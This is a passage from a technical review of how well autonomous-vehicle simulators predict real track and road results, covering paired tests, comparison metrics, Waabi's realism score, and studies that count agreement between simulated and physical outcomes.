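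In this method, a real vehicle is mainly a costly fallback when no simulation is good enough. The method takes the models' validity domains as an input, so it doesn't use the vehicle to check the simulation. Steimle and colleagues acknowledge that metrics for determining these domains exist for some vehicle-dynamics models but not for every type of model, including sensor models. An automated version of the method would strictly have to reject every model whose domain nobody has determined objectively, and many tests with simulated sensors would then have to move to real vehicles. For now, the method relies on expert judgement where these metrics are missing. The paper also summarises a method by Böde and colleagues in which simulation is used to verify the safety of the driving function and driving tests are used to validate the simulation models. The aim is to find the cheapest mix of the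 two that reaches a required level of confidence.

Wood and colleagues give real vehicles both jobs. Their proving-ground tests examine the complete system in critical traffic and also validate the software and hardware simulations. They assign the rest of the work by component:

- Perception needs mainly recordings from tracks and public roads, which engineers replay through the software and compare with reference data. Purely synthetic input is insufficient, though it can help to find edge cases.
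- Planning can rely mainly on software simulation, because its input is a list of objects that engineers can generate easily. The guide also strongly recommends replaying recordings from public roads.
- For motion control, engineers can simulate many combinations of tyres, friction and other factors to find the worst one, and then check the simulation with a smaller number of tests in the vehicle.

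For some conditions, no single test environment is adequate. Wood and colleagues say that a proving ground cannot reproduce heavy fog, while imperfect sensor models limit what a simulated result can show. A developer would have to combine evidence such as recordings from real fog and tests of individual sensors.

In *Adaptive functional testing for autonomous trucks* (2019), Elgharbawy, Scherhaufer and colleagues propose a comparable division of testing for automated trucks at Daimler. They test system integration and the many vehicle variants on hardware benches and proving grounds, replay large volumes of recorded data to assess sensor availability, and observe normal driving in the field to assess reliability.

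### An illustrative assumption, from claim to test result

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "safety risk with an AV is tolerable" in Popov's slides. Developers divide it until they reach claims that specific evidence can support. Elgharbawy and colleagues, for example, divide the acceptance of residual risk into six sub-goals and name the test methods for each. Suppose one detailed claim is that the car, driving at 50 km/h in steady rain, will not hit a pedestrian who steps out. The evidence is the 100 simulated passes. All numbers below are illustrative.

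The team writes down the assumption behind the passes: the current lidar unit and perception software first detect an adult in a dark, wet coat at 40 metres or more in rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour. It specifies the hardware, software, weather and person because a change in any of them could alter the detection distance.

Next, the team lists the results that depend on the assumption, including those from the 100 pedestrian scenarios and any cyclist scenarios that use the same lidar model in rain. Planner tests that bypassed the sensors are unaffected.

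The team sets the tolerance by working out how large an error would change the verdict. The 26-metre limit holds only if the other inputs are right, so the team recalculates it with the worst values in its plausible ranges, a delay of 0.6 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared. The car then travels 8.3 metres before braking and 24.1 metres while braking, about 32.4 metres in total, which the team rounds up to 33. The 40-metre figure can therefore be 7 metres too high without changing the verdict at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h the car would need 36 metres even with the original delay and braking, which leaves less than 4 metres of tolerance.

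The team can't stage this situation with a real pedestrian on a public road, so it chooses a proving ground with sprinklers and a dummy, and checks these two substitutes separately. Engineers run a bench test to compare how strongly the dummy's wet coat and real wet coats reflect laser light. They also use recordings from rainy roads to check whether a roadside post first appears in the lidar data at about the same distance as under the sprinklers. Steimle and colleagues call such substitutes "emulated" elements, and in 2021 they knew of no efforts to develop validity metrics for them.

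Before the first run, the team decides how to interpret each outcome. It plans 30 approaches and allows for a measurement error of 1 metre.

- Pass: the lidar first detects the dummy at 34 metres or more on all 30 valid approaches.
- Fail: on at least one valid approach, the lidar first detects the dummy at less than 32 metres.
- Inconclusive: anything else, such as a shortest distance of 33 metres, or too few valid approaches because the sprinklers delivered too little water.

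The team needs more approaches to rule out rarer late detections. If the test fails, the team can no longer use the 100 passes as evidence, and if the result is inconclusive, it can't use them until it has repeated the test. A pass with detection distances of around 36 metres would support the verdicts at 50 km/h but refute the 40-metre figure, so the team should correct the lidar model before anyone uses it for 60 km/h.

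The safety case can then cite the result, along with the software version, the lidar unit, the measured rainfall and the raw logs. The University of York notes that without good logs, engineers may be unable to determine what state the system was in when it failed. Wood and colleagues want developers to repeat any validation test that a design change may have affected, so the safety case can rely on the result only until such a change.

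### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A team can't rank or test an assumption it hasn't identified, as in the earlier example of lorry spray. The term "reality of interest", which Steimle and colleagues take from a NASA standard, helps explain why lists of assumptions are incomplete. A simulation model includes only the attributes that its developers or users consider relevant. Most omissions are harmless, such as leaving the moon's gravity out of a vehicle model, an example from Wood and colleagues. But a harmful omission is no easier to spot by inspecting the code, because the missing attribute doesn't appear in it.

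A team can find some omissions by asking what each model of the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle leaves out. Checking validity domains after a run can also reveal unexpected behaviour by the car, such as the sharp lane change. Neither method is likely to find everything. Wood and colleagues consider it impossible to foresee every combination of sun angle, pedestrians' clothing and objects that may hide pedestrians. The University of York argues that some vehicle tests will always be necessary, because simulation and analysis are less suited to showing that a system can withstand unknown triggering conditions.

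Planned field tests are more likely to reveal such problems if the team records more than its prediction requires. In the rain test, the prediction concerns only the distance of first detection. If the team logs only that distance, it won't notice that the lidar detected the dummy at 38 metres and then lost it at 25.

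## How is a simulated run compared with a real one?

If a team has measured one quantity, such as the distance at which a lidar first detects a dummy, it can compare that figure directly with the simulator's. Comparing a whole drive is harder, because the car reacts to what it senses and a small early difference can change the rest of the drive. Teams therefore use paired tests, running the same scenario once in reality and once in simulation and comparing the results. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 132 compared simulated and real results directly.

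### The steps of a paired test

Volvo Cars used paired tests to check a simulator that it had built for its own use. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, describe the work. The simulator runs the car's decision, planning and control software in a virtual world. Its sensors are ideal, meaning that they correctly report every object that is in range and in view. The engineers designed three kinds of scenario:

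- Stationary target: the car approaches a stopped vehicle at 70 km/h.
- Cut-in: the car is travelling at 30 km/h when a vehicle doing 20 km/h moves into its lane and brakes gently.
- Cut-out: on a bend, at 55 km/h, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle that it had been hiding.

In a paired test, engineers first fit instruments to the car and the targets. At the AstaZero proving ground, Volvo's target was a soft dummy car on a low motorised platform that followed a path exported from the simulator. A robot in the test car logged the positions of both vehicles but did not drive.

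The team also needs a reference measurement that is much more accurate than the car's own sensors, because it is also trying to measure those sensors' errors. In *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues (2019) used satellite positioning with corrections from an antenna at a known location, which gave positions to within 1 cm and speeds to within 0.05 km/h.

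Next, the team rebuilds the scenario in the simulator as it happened on the track, because target vehicles don't follow their planned paths exactly. Volvo's engineers set the simulated car's speed to the average from the track runs and matched the target's trajectory. They also ran the same version of the driving software on the track and in the simulator, because otherwise they couldn't have told whether a discrepancy came from the simulator or the software.

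Then the team aligns the clocks. At 50 km/h, an offset of a tenth of a second between two logs looks like a position error of 1.4 metres. The Volvo engineers aligned their runs by distance instead of time. They measured how far the car was from the target when it began to respond in each run, and took the shortest of these distances. They then went back to a point where the car was still driving steadily, and lined up all the runs there. This point needs to come before the response, because lining the runs up at the start of braking would make a car that braked half a second late look just like one that braked on time.

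### Why one run on each side is too few

No two track runs are identical, so Volvo drove each scenario five times. Simulated runs can vary too, because many driving simulators aren't deterministic. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) defines a deterministic simulation as one that always gives the same result from the same history of states and actions.

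Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control*, simulated a lap that an autonomous race car had driven at Monza at up to 267 km/h. They ran one unchanged simulation 30 times, and the results varied even with no simulated sensor noise. They give two causes. The software modules run in parallel, so small changes in computing time affect when each module receives its data, and the solver inside the steering controller is non-deterministic.

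Sagmeister and colleagues mainly compared the runs by the car's largest sideways deviation from its planned path. The average of the 30 simulated runs was about 10 cm away from the real value, but the best run was within 2.7% of it. Reporting only the best run would make the simulator look far better than it is. The researchers had only one real lap, and they say that wind or a dirty patch of track could explain some of the remaining difference. More real laps would have shown whether that difference was a lasting error in the model.

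A hypothetical calculation shows how much repetition helps. Suppose the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian dummy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 metre, both on the track and in simulation. The uncertainty (standard error) of the difference between the two averages is

√(1/number of real runs + 1/number of simulated runs) metres

If results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 metre, both on the road and in simulation, the standard error of the difference between the real and simulated averages is 1.4 metres with one run on each side. A model error of 1 metre would then be hard to distinguish from random variation. Five runs on each side reduce the standard error to 0.63 metres. Five real runs and a thousand simulated ones reduce it only to 0.45 metres, because more simulated runs don't reduce the uncertainty in the real average.

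Poor repeatability also makes it hard to compare software versions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a simulator that needed about a minute to process 57 seconds of driving, with a delay that built up during the run. If a test result changed after a software update, the engineers couldn't assume the update was the cause.

### Measures, from traffic to verdict

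In *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a report for the UK organisation Zenzic, Zhang distinguishes several levels at which teams can compare simulation with reality: traffic, vehicles, the driving system and its sensors. At the traffic level, the basic quantities are density, speed and volume, where volume = density × speed. Matching only one of them is not enough, because 20 vehicles per kilometre at 90 km/h and 40 per kilometre at 45 km/h both give a volume of 1,800 vehicles an hour. For the driving system, engineers can feed identical sensor data to the real and simulated versions and compare the planned paths or steering commands.

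The table gives common measures for sensors, vehicles and outcomes. In the formulas, m is a value measured in the real run, g is the simulated value at the same moment, and m̄ and ḡ are their averages.

| What the team compares | Measure | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor output | Detection rate | moments at which the sensor reports the target ÷ moments at which the target is in view |
| Sensor output | Position error | distance between the reported position and the reference position |
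| Path of the vehicle | Mean trajectory error | Σ(distance between real and simulated positions) ÷ number of moments |
| Shape of a signal, such as speed | Pearson correlation, r | Σ(m − m̄)(g − ḡ) ÷ √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²] |
| Size of a signal's error | Relative root mean squared error (RRMSE) | √[Σ(m − g)² ÷ Σm²] |
| Closeness to a collision | Time-to-collision | gap ÷ closing speed |
| Test result | Verdict agreement | paired scenarios with the same verdict ÷ all paired scenarios |

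Correlation measures whether two signals rise and fall together, so it can be high even when they are far apart. If the simulated braking were always exactly 20% too strong, r would still be 1, but RRMSE would be 20%. A low RRMSE can still mean a large error in metres. For a gap of around 40 metres, an RRMSE of 13% is an error of about 5 metres.

The share of scenarios in which the simulated and real verdicts agree can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a team runs 100 scenarios both in simulation and on a track. The car passes 90 in both settings and fails 4 in both. It passes 5 in simulation but fails them on the track, and does the opposite in 1. The verdicts agree 94% of the time, but the simulation missed five of the nine track failures. A team should therefore report the two kinds of disagreement separately.

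Few researchers compare the verdicts from simulated and real runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 107 studies that measured sensing or perception and 96 that measured driving behaviour or trajectory. Only 34 measured safety outcomes, of which 8 used pass/fail or disengagement rates and 12 used time-to-collision or a related measure.

### What the Volvo study found

Volvo's engineers used correlation and RRMSE to compare the car's speed, acceleration and distance to the target in simulation and on the track. Most correlations were above 0.9, but the RRMSE varied more across the individual track runs.

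| Scenario | Distance to target | Speed | Forward acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary target | 5–17% | 4–5% | 15–19% |
| Cut-in | 13–17% | 2–3% | 21–23% |
| Cut-out | 8–44% | 4–9% | 21–37% |

Fei and colleagues call an error below 10% excellent and one above 30% poor. On that scale, the simulator predicted speed very well and braking only moderately well. The cut-out scenario, in which the car has to react abruptly, gave the worst results. They attribute these to two runs that went less well on the track, which is plausible but hard to confirm with only four cut-out runs in the results. Averaging the track runs before the comparison reduced the distance error for the cut-out to 14%, although it had been 44% in one run. The average conceals that run, which a safety assessment needs to explain.

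The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because in all three scenarios the car approaches something and slows down, and any reasonable simulator will produce curves of roughly the right shape. The paper also relies on very small p-values, but the usual test assumes independent samples, and readings taken a fraction of a second apart are not independent. The study is good evidence that the simulated car slows down much as the real one does, but it didn't compare the verdicts from simulated and real runs. None of its measures gives the smallest gap to the target, which determines whether there is a collision.

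### Similar paths, different verdicts

The car in the earlier example, driving at 50 km/h in the rain, might detect the pedestrian dummy at 26.6 metres and brake at 5 metres per second squared both on the track and in the simulator. If it reacts after 0.5 seconds in the simulator, it stops a little under 40 cm short of the dummy. If its computer takes 0.05 seconds longer on the track, the real car travels 0.7 metres further before braking and hits the dummy at between 6 and 7 km/h.

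The two paths are never more than 0.7 metres apart, and the speed curves are almost identical. The runs would score as an excellent match on every measure of trajectory or correlation, but the vehicle passed in simulation and failed on the track. The same error would be harmless if the pedestrian were at 40 metres, so simulated passes with very small margins need the closest checking.

Paths can also differ greatly without affecting safety, for instance if the real car brakes earlier and more gently than the simulated one. A team checking the safety verdict should compare the smallest gap or time-to-collision as well as the paths.

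A difference between simulation and reality in a single component can reverse a test result. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compared real drives with two simulations of the same scenario. The driving system never completed the scenario with ordinary simulator images, but when the images were reconstructed from real recordings, it completed every run and stayed closer to the real path. The choice of simulator can matter just as much. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows a lane-keeping system that stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it on the same road in two others, so at least one of the three results must be wrong about the real car.

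### Comparing whole distributions

When both sides vary, a team can compare the full spread of results as well as the averages. One way is the area validation metric, which Roy and Oberkampf proposed in 2011 and which *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) explains. It uses cumulative distributions. For any value x, the cumulative distribution F(x) is the share of runs with a result of x or less. The metric is the area between the real and the simulated curve:

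area = ∫ |F_real(x) − F_sim(x)| dx

Suppose the car stops at these distances from the dummy in five runs on each side:

- Track: 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 metres
- Simulator: 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 metres

Both averages are 5 metres, so comparing them would show no error, but the cumulative curves differ. Between 2 and 4 metres, the real curve is at 20% and the simulated one is at zero, which adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 metres to the area between the curves.

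| Range | Real curve | Simulated curve | Contribution to the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 m | 20% | 0% | 0.4 m |
| 4 to 5 m | 40% | 20% | 0.2 m |
| 5 to 6 m | 60% | 80% | 0.2 m |
| 6 to 8 m | 80% | 100% | 0.4 m |

The total is 1.2 metres. The metric has the same unit as the measurement, so the team can compare it with the margin the car needs. If the test requires a gap of at least 3 metres, the car passes all five simulated runs but only four of the five real ones.

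The area will rarely be zero even for a perfect simulator, because two small samples from the same source seldom match exactly. It also ignores which simulated run corresponds to which real run. That does little harm when all the runs repeat one scenario, but can be badly misleading across many different scenarios. Raquel Urtasun, head of the self-driving truck company Waabi, gives an example in *Simulator realism* (2025). A simulated truck might brake hard because it falsely detects pedestrians in crowds, while the real truck does so because it falsely detects scraps of tyre on the motorway. If the two brake hard equally often, the distributions match, although the simulator has reproduced none of the real failures.

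### Replaying a recorded drive

A developer with a large fleet has recordings of millions of real runs. Its engineers can rerun one in simulation, which is called resimulation, instead of staging a scenario on a track. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes how Waymo does this with each candidate software release, in either an open or a closed loop. A closed-loop run starts at a chosen moment in the recording and continues with simulated data.

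Resimulation can fail to reproduce a real drive even when the software is unchanged. Wagner and colleagues recorded a test car travelling at 100 km/h when another vehicle cut in and braked. The car braked and stayed in its lane, but in resimulation the same software began to change lanes to the left.

The simulated car reacted about a second earlier than the real one. To find out why, the engineers measured the error after every step. The real car's sensors had placed the other vehicle about 1.4 metres too far away, but at 100 km/h that accounts for a delay of only 0.05 seconds. Most of the difference came from a delay in the sensor data. The real car calculated the other vehicle's speed largely from changes in its position, so the reported speed lagged behind the actual speed. The simulator needed a physically consistent description of the scenario, and fitting one to the recorded positions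 removed the lag. The simulated car therefore detected the braking sooner.

This error made the simulated drive look safer than the real one. By Wagner and colleagues' measure of accident risk, the real drive was more than ten times as risky as its resimulation. They then simulated 300 variations of the cut-in, and the results clustered around the resimulated drive, as one would expect from a simulator that still lacked the delay. To correct the error, they propose a sensor model that reproduces the delays and offsets found in each type of scenario.

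Another problem is that other road users in a simple replay repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the simulated car does. If new software drives more slowly than the old version did, the recorded vehicle behind will run into it, although a real driver would have braked. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) gives this example of a false collision, and *AETHER* (2026) reports that replay systematically attributes collisions to the driving software when they are artefacts of the simulation.

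Newer simulators reconstruct a scene from recordings and generate the images and lidar data that the sensors would have captured from a slightly different position. These data also get worse as the simulated car moves further from the recorded path, because the simulator has less to work with. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) found that one such reconstruction rapidly lost realism with distance from the path, while video from NVIDIA's own generative model lost much less. *AETHER* estimates how far the car can move from the path before its sensor data become unreliable, which earlier simulators of this kind did not report.

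Open-loop comparison avoids these problems but is an easier test. *RealEngine* (2025) gave driving software real and then simulated sensor data for the same scenes and compared its planning scores:

gap = |score on real data − score on simulated data| ÷ the larger of the two scores

The gap was about 1%, which suggests the simulated sensor data were close to the real data along the recorded path. In a closed loop, small errors can accumulate and carry the car away from that path, and an open-loop figure doesn't measure how quickly that happens.

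### Calibration is not validation

Engineers calibrate a model by adjusting its settings until its output matches real measurements. They validate it by checking its predictions against measurements they didn't use for calibration. If a real lidar first detects a dummy at 20 metres and the engineers set the simulated range to 20 metres, the simulation will match that test even if its predictions for other conditions are wrong.

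In the Volvo study, engineers set the simulated sensor's range to match the track runs, then compared the simulator with those same runs. This is reasonable for their purpose, which was to learn how the car responds once it has detected something. The results are therefore evidence about planning and braking, but not about whether the simulator can predict when the car will detect a target.

Sagmeister and colleagues had no tyre data, so they fitted the tyre model to recordings of the real car. They then found that near the limit of grip, a 10% change in tyre grip altered the simulated result over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications they tried, such as leaving out the shift of weight between the wheels. In gentle driving, the same change made very little difference. A team that calibrated and checked its model only in gentle driving could therefore have the grip wrong by 10% and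 not notice until the car had to swerve.

New data should therefore differ from the calibration data in the ways that matter for the model's use. Suppose a team fits its lidar model with 20 approaches to a dummy in 5 millimetres of rain per hour. Ten more approaches in the same rain would show whether the fit is stable, but a much harder test would be ten approaches in 10 millimetres per hour, which would show whether the model has captured the effect of rain. If the team then adjusts the model to fit this second set, that set also becomes calibration data, and the team needs a third.

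### Waabi's 99.7%

In March 2025, Waabi announced that its simulator, Waabi World, had a realism score of 99.7%. It is the best-known attempt to sum up paired tests in one number. The company rebuilds a recorded drive as a digital copy, including the other road users and the weather, and uses the copy to start a closed-loop simulation with the same software release as the real truck. It then compares the truck's two trajectories:

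realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun's article doesn't define "relative". In a Transport Topics interview, *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun said that when a truck at 30 metres per second advances 30 metres, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Ten centimetres is about 0.3% of 30 metres, so the score seems to measure error as a share of the distance travelled.

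Each simulated snippet lasts about 20 seconds, during which a truck at that speed covers 600 metres. If the error grew in proportion to distance, 0.3% would come to 1.8 metres by the end. The score doesn't separate error along the road, where 1.8 metres would seldom matter, from sideways error, where it would put part of the truck in the next lane.

The score also doesn't show how the simulator performs in rare or near-crash situations. Urtasun's article illustrates it with five ordinary lane changes and merges, which scored from 99.0% to 99.8%. According to Transport Topics, Waabi ran many thousands of snippets, including hard braking and oncoming traffic, but the company has published no separate score for those situations. Waabi calls the 99.7% an average, and an average can hide a few bad results. If 99% of snippets scored 99.9% and the remaining 1% scored 80%, the average would still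 be 99.7%. The method is also limited because a paired score needs a real drive for comparison, and Urtasun points out that staging dangerous situations is often impossible or unethical.

Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival company Wayve, called the match in trajectory a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details. That seems fair. The method is sound, and better than comparing aggregate statistics, and the figure supports the claim that the simulator reproduces routine motorway driving. To support a safety case, Waabi would need to publish the spread of scores, the results for hard braking and near misses, and how often the verdicts agreed. It would also need to show that the scored drives were separate from the data it used to build the simulator. Even so, Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported that other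 companies don't share similar measurements, although Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date.

### Seventeen practical obstacles

In practice, much of the difficulty is getting usable data. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025), in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, report on a three-year Swedish project in which nine partners from industry and research compared track tests with simulations. The partners shared a Volvo XC90 fitted with sensors and open-source driving software, and divided five use cases among themselves. At the end, seven participants listed the problems they had met, and ten people answered a follow-up survey. Only six of the resulting 17 challenges were technical. The others concerned resources, unclear requirements and organisation.

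Several problems affect the basic steps of a paired test. Real and simulated logs didn't share the same time steps, so the partners had to align them afterwards. Sensors failed during track sessions, which left gaps in the data and fewer test cases with complete results. Engineers sometimes discovered a fault only when they processed the data, after the track booking had ended. Each scenario also had too few runs to support statistically significant conclusions. The participants suggested trial runs, automatic log checks during the session and spare days on the track, all of which cost money that research projects often lack.

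Sensors were harder to model, and all ten survey respondents had encountered the problem of matching simulated sensors to real ones. The partners mostly had to use ideal sensor models that never miss an object, because suppliers treat the weaknesses of their sensors as trade secrets. This secrecy makes physical testing more important, since it may be the only way for a vehicle developer to learn how a sensor behaves in bad conditions.

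The partners also had no agreed standard for how closely a simulated run should match a real one. Participants said that existing frameworks call for credible simulations but don't specify which measures or thresholds to use. One participant suggested requiring simulated results to fall within statistical limits derived from the real runs. This would base the threshold on measured data, but if there are only a few real runs and they vary widely, the limits will be so broad that a poor simulator could meet them.

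## How often do simulated results hold on the track and the road?

Researchers have rarely run the same driving tests in simulation and with a physical vehicle and counted how often the results agreed. The few counts that exist vary widely. In the best-known experiment with a full-size car, track tests confirmed most of the simulated results. In a newer experiment with a small model car, simulation predicted none of the real failures, and all the failures it did predict were false alarms.

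### What 235 studies compared with reality

The broadest survey is an October 2026 mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues. They searched for peer-reviewed work published since 2018, found 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measure or reduce the reality gap in testing. Of these, 76% propose a way to reduce the gap, and 94% report some validation or measurement. The measures fall into four families (sensor data, ADS behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), but only 61 studies use measures from more than one family. Nine studies cover at least three families, and three of those cover all four.

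A study that measures only lidar data cannot show whether an error in that data would change what the ADS does or the verdict. Even a study that measures all four families can show this only if the researchers trace how an error in one affects the next. It is unclear from the mapping how many studies do that.

The mapping also records what each study used as its reference, the thing it compared its results with.

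| Reference | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real road, traffic, sensing and vehicle control | 55 |
| Real road, traffic and sensing, without vehicle control | 49 |
| None of these parts | 40 |
| Simulation throughout | 14 |
| Other combinations | 77 |

"Real" in this table includes recordings. Five of the 55 studies in the first row used only recorded data, while the other 50 included experiments with physical vehicles or hardware. Like any open-loop comparison, a comparison with recorded images can show whether a simulated camera is accurate but not whether the car would have stopped.

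A study may also have used its real data to build the simulator instead of testing it. When a study does test an improvement, it often compares the new simulation with the old one. Even if a new lidar model halves the error, the remaining error may still let a vehicle pass a simulated test when it would collide in reality. Of the 103 studies that only propose a remedy, 15 do not substantively evaluate it.

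Outsiders can rarely count for themselves how often simulated results held in field tests, because 188 of the 235 studies publish no code, data or other material. The mapping study also excludes industrial reports, so it covers little of what companies know from their own tests.

### From simulation to a full-size car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked simulated results on a track. Their Lincoln MKZ ran Apollo 3.5, a version of Baidu's open-source driving software. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The researchers built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a proving ground in California, and simulated 1,294 variations of the pedestrian's timing. They called a run unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres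 behind the front bumper. About 2% of the simulated runs were unsafe.

They then chose seven variations and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Simulated result | Variations | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe variations | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the track runs that simulation had predicted to be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs predicted to be safe, 93.3% were safe. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 24% to 91% for the first rate and 68% to almost 100% for the second. Repeated runs of one variation are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

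The 93.3% is also less reassuring than it sounds. Simulation labelled about 1,268 of the 1,294 variations safe and flagged the other 26 as possibly unsafe. If 1% of those labelled safe were unsafe on a real road, the simulator would have missed about 13 dangerous variations, and some of the 26 it flagged would be false alarms. Fifteen track runs are too few to show whether the share is 1% or several times that.

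Simulated and track results agreed less closely on distances than on whether the car passed or failed. In one variation the closest distance was 4.8 metres in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. In the only test that the car passed in simulation but failed on the track, the simulated car stayed 5.9 metres from the pedestrian and the real one came within 1.9 metres. Some of this spread arose because staff started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timing from the track. Real and simulated paths still differed by about 0.9 to 1.4 metres on average after they adjusted for differences in timing. The repeated simulations differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres.

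Simulation was useful despite these errors because four of the six unsafe runs came from indecisive planning, which a simulator can find without accurate sensor data. In those four, the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Only the collision involved a failure of perception, when the software lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. The software dates from January 2019, so the rates are not estimates for current systems.

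*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports a full-size experiment from November 2026 on a controller for one manoeuvre, the J-turn, rather than a complete ADS. In a J-turn, a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards. The controller met the paper's criteria in 16.9% of 1,152 simulated combinations of weather, starting conditions and switching times, compared with a reported success rate of 90% in the conditions for which its developers had tuned it. A Mini Cooper then performed two J-turns in an open car park, at a low speed where the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed.

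| Measure | Simulation (average of accepted runs) | First real run | Second real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 17.0 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Peak roll of the body | 0.25° | 2.6° | 1.9° |

Both real turns were within the 10-degree tolerance, so the prediction held, but the forces did not match at all. Speed explains part of the difference in acceleration, because the real car reached 5.6 metres per second and a comparison set of simulated runs reached 12.8. Speed cannot explain the difference in roll, because a car leans more when it accelerates harder sideways, yet the simulated car accelerated harder and leaned about a tenth as much. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. A team that had measured only the heading would have missed this discrepancy and might have trusted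 the simulator to predict a rollover.

The experiment had only two real runs, both in conditions chosen for safety, so it tested none of the 957 simulated failures. Field tests of any dangerous manoeuvre have the same problem, because the predictions that most need checking are also the least safe to test.

The driving software may also change between the simulator and the car. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports one engineer's account of neural networks that behave differently after being converted and compressed for a vehicle's computer. When this happens, a simulation that runs the original network on a workstation tests a slightly different system. The account does not give a measured rate, but a paired test can easily check for the difference by logging the network's output on both machines.

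### Small cars and repeated failures

Researchers can let a system fail repeatedly on a model car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16-scale electric car, steered from camera images by one of three neural networks, and a digital twin, a simulated copy of the same car and track. They disturbed the images with effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog, in 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, and ran one lap of each combination on the real track and one in simulation. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early the failure came.

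The score was the same in 58% of the combinations, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The pattern reversed for adversarial attacks, which are image changes computed to make a network steer wrongly. Of 36 attacks, 20 had the same effect in both settings and the other 16 did more harm in simulation. The simulator therefore tended to underestimate the harm from one kind of disturbance and overestimate it from another, so a developer could not correct its results with a single safety margin.

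Agreement on severity includes many cases in which the car failed badly in both settings. For a safety argument, it matters more how many simulated passes held in reality. Stocco and colleagues analysed 86 laps that the car completed without failure in simulation, and 25 of them failed in reality. The network's uncertainty about its steering in simulation was a warning sign for most of these failures. The most uncertain passes, about half of the laps, included 21 of the 25 that failed.

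In undisturbed driving, steering angles did not differ significantly between the real and simulated tracks, but the car's position in the lane did. Small errors and mechanical delays can add up to a different path even if the steering commands look alike. The researchers trained each network separately for the two tracks, so some of the differences may come from the networks and not from the simulator.

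A later experiment avoided that problem by using the same driving systems in every test setting. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small car around obstacles on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end system, in which a single network turned camera images into commands, and a modular system with lidar perception and a separate planner. They compared real driving with ordinary simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which they inserted virtual objects into real sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

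| Test | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles, both systems | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hard obstacles, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

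The simulated and real results agreed on the easy tests, but the real car's seven failures all occurred in tests that it had passed in simulation. The five simulated failures all occurred in one test, which the real car passed. A developer who used these simulations to choose between the two systems for the hard obstacles would have chosen the worse one.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs in both settings, and the difference between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. So the failures arose because the simulated lidar data was cleaner than the real data. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate, with left turns 45% too tight, but this affected the outcome less.

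Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in every test. This is encouraging, but only a few objects are virtual and the car, room and sensors are real, so there is much less to simulate incorrectly. A mixed reality test also takes nearly as long as a real one, because a physical car has to drive every run.

None of these rates applies directly to a full-size car, which has better sensors, drives much faster and meets other traffic. Only one of the 235 studies in the mapping set out to examine whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a large one. The causes are more likely than the rates to apply to a full-size car, since its lidar also produces messier data than an ideal sensor model.

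### When two simulators disagree

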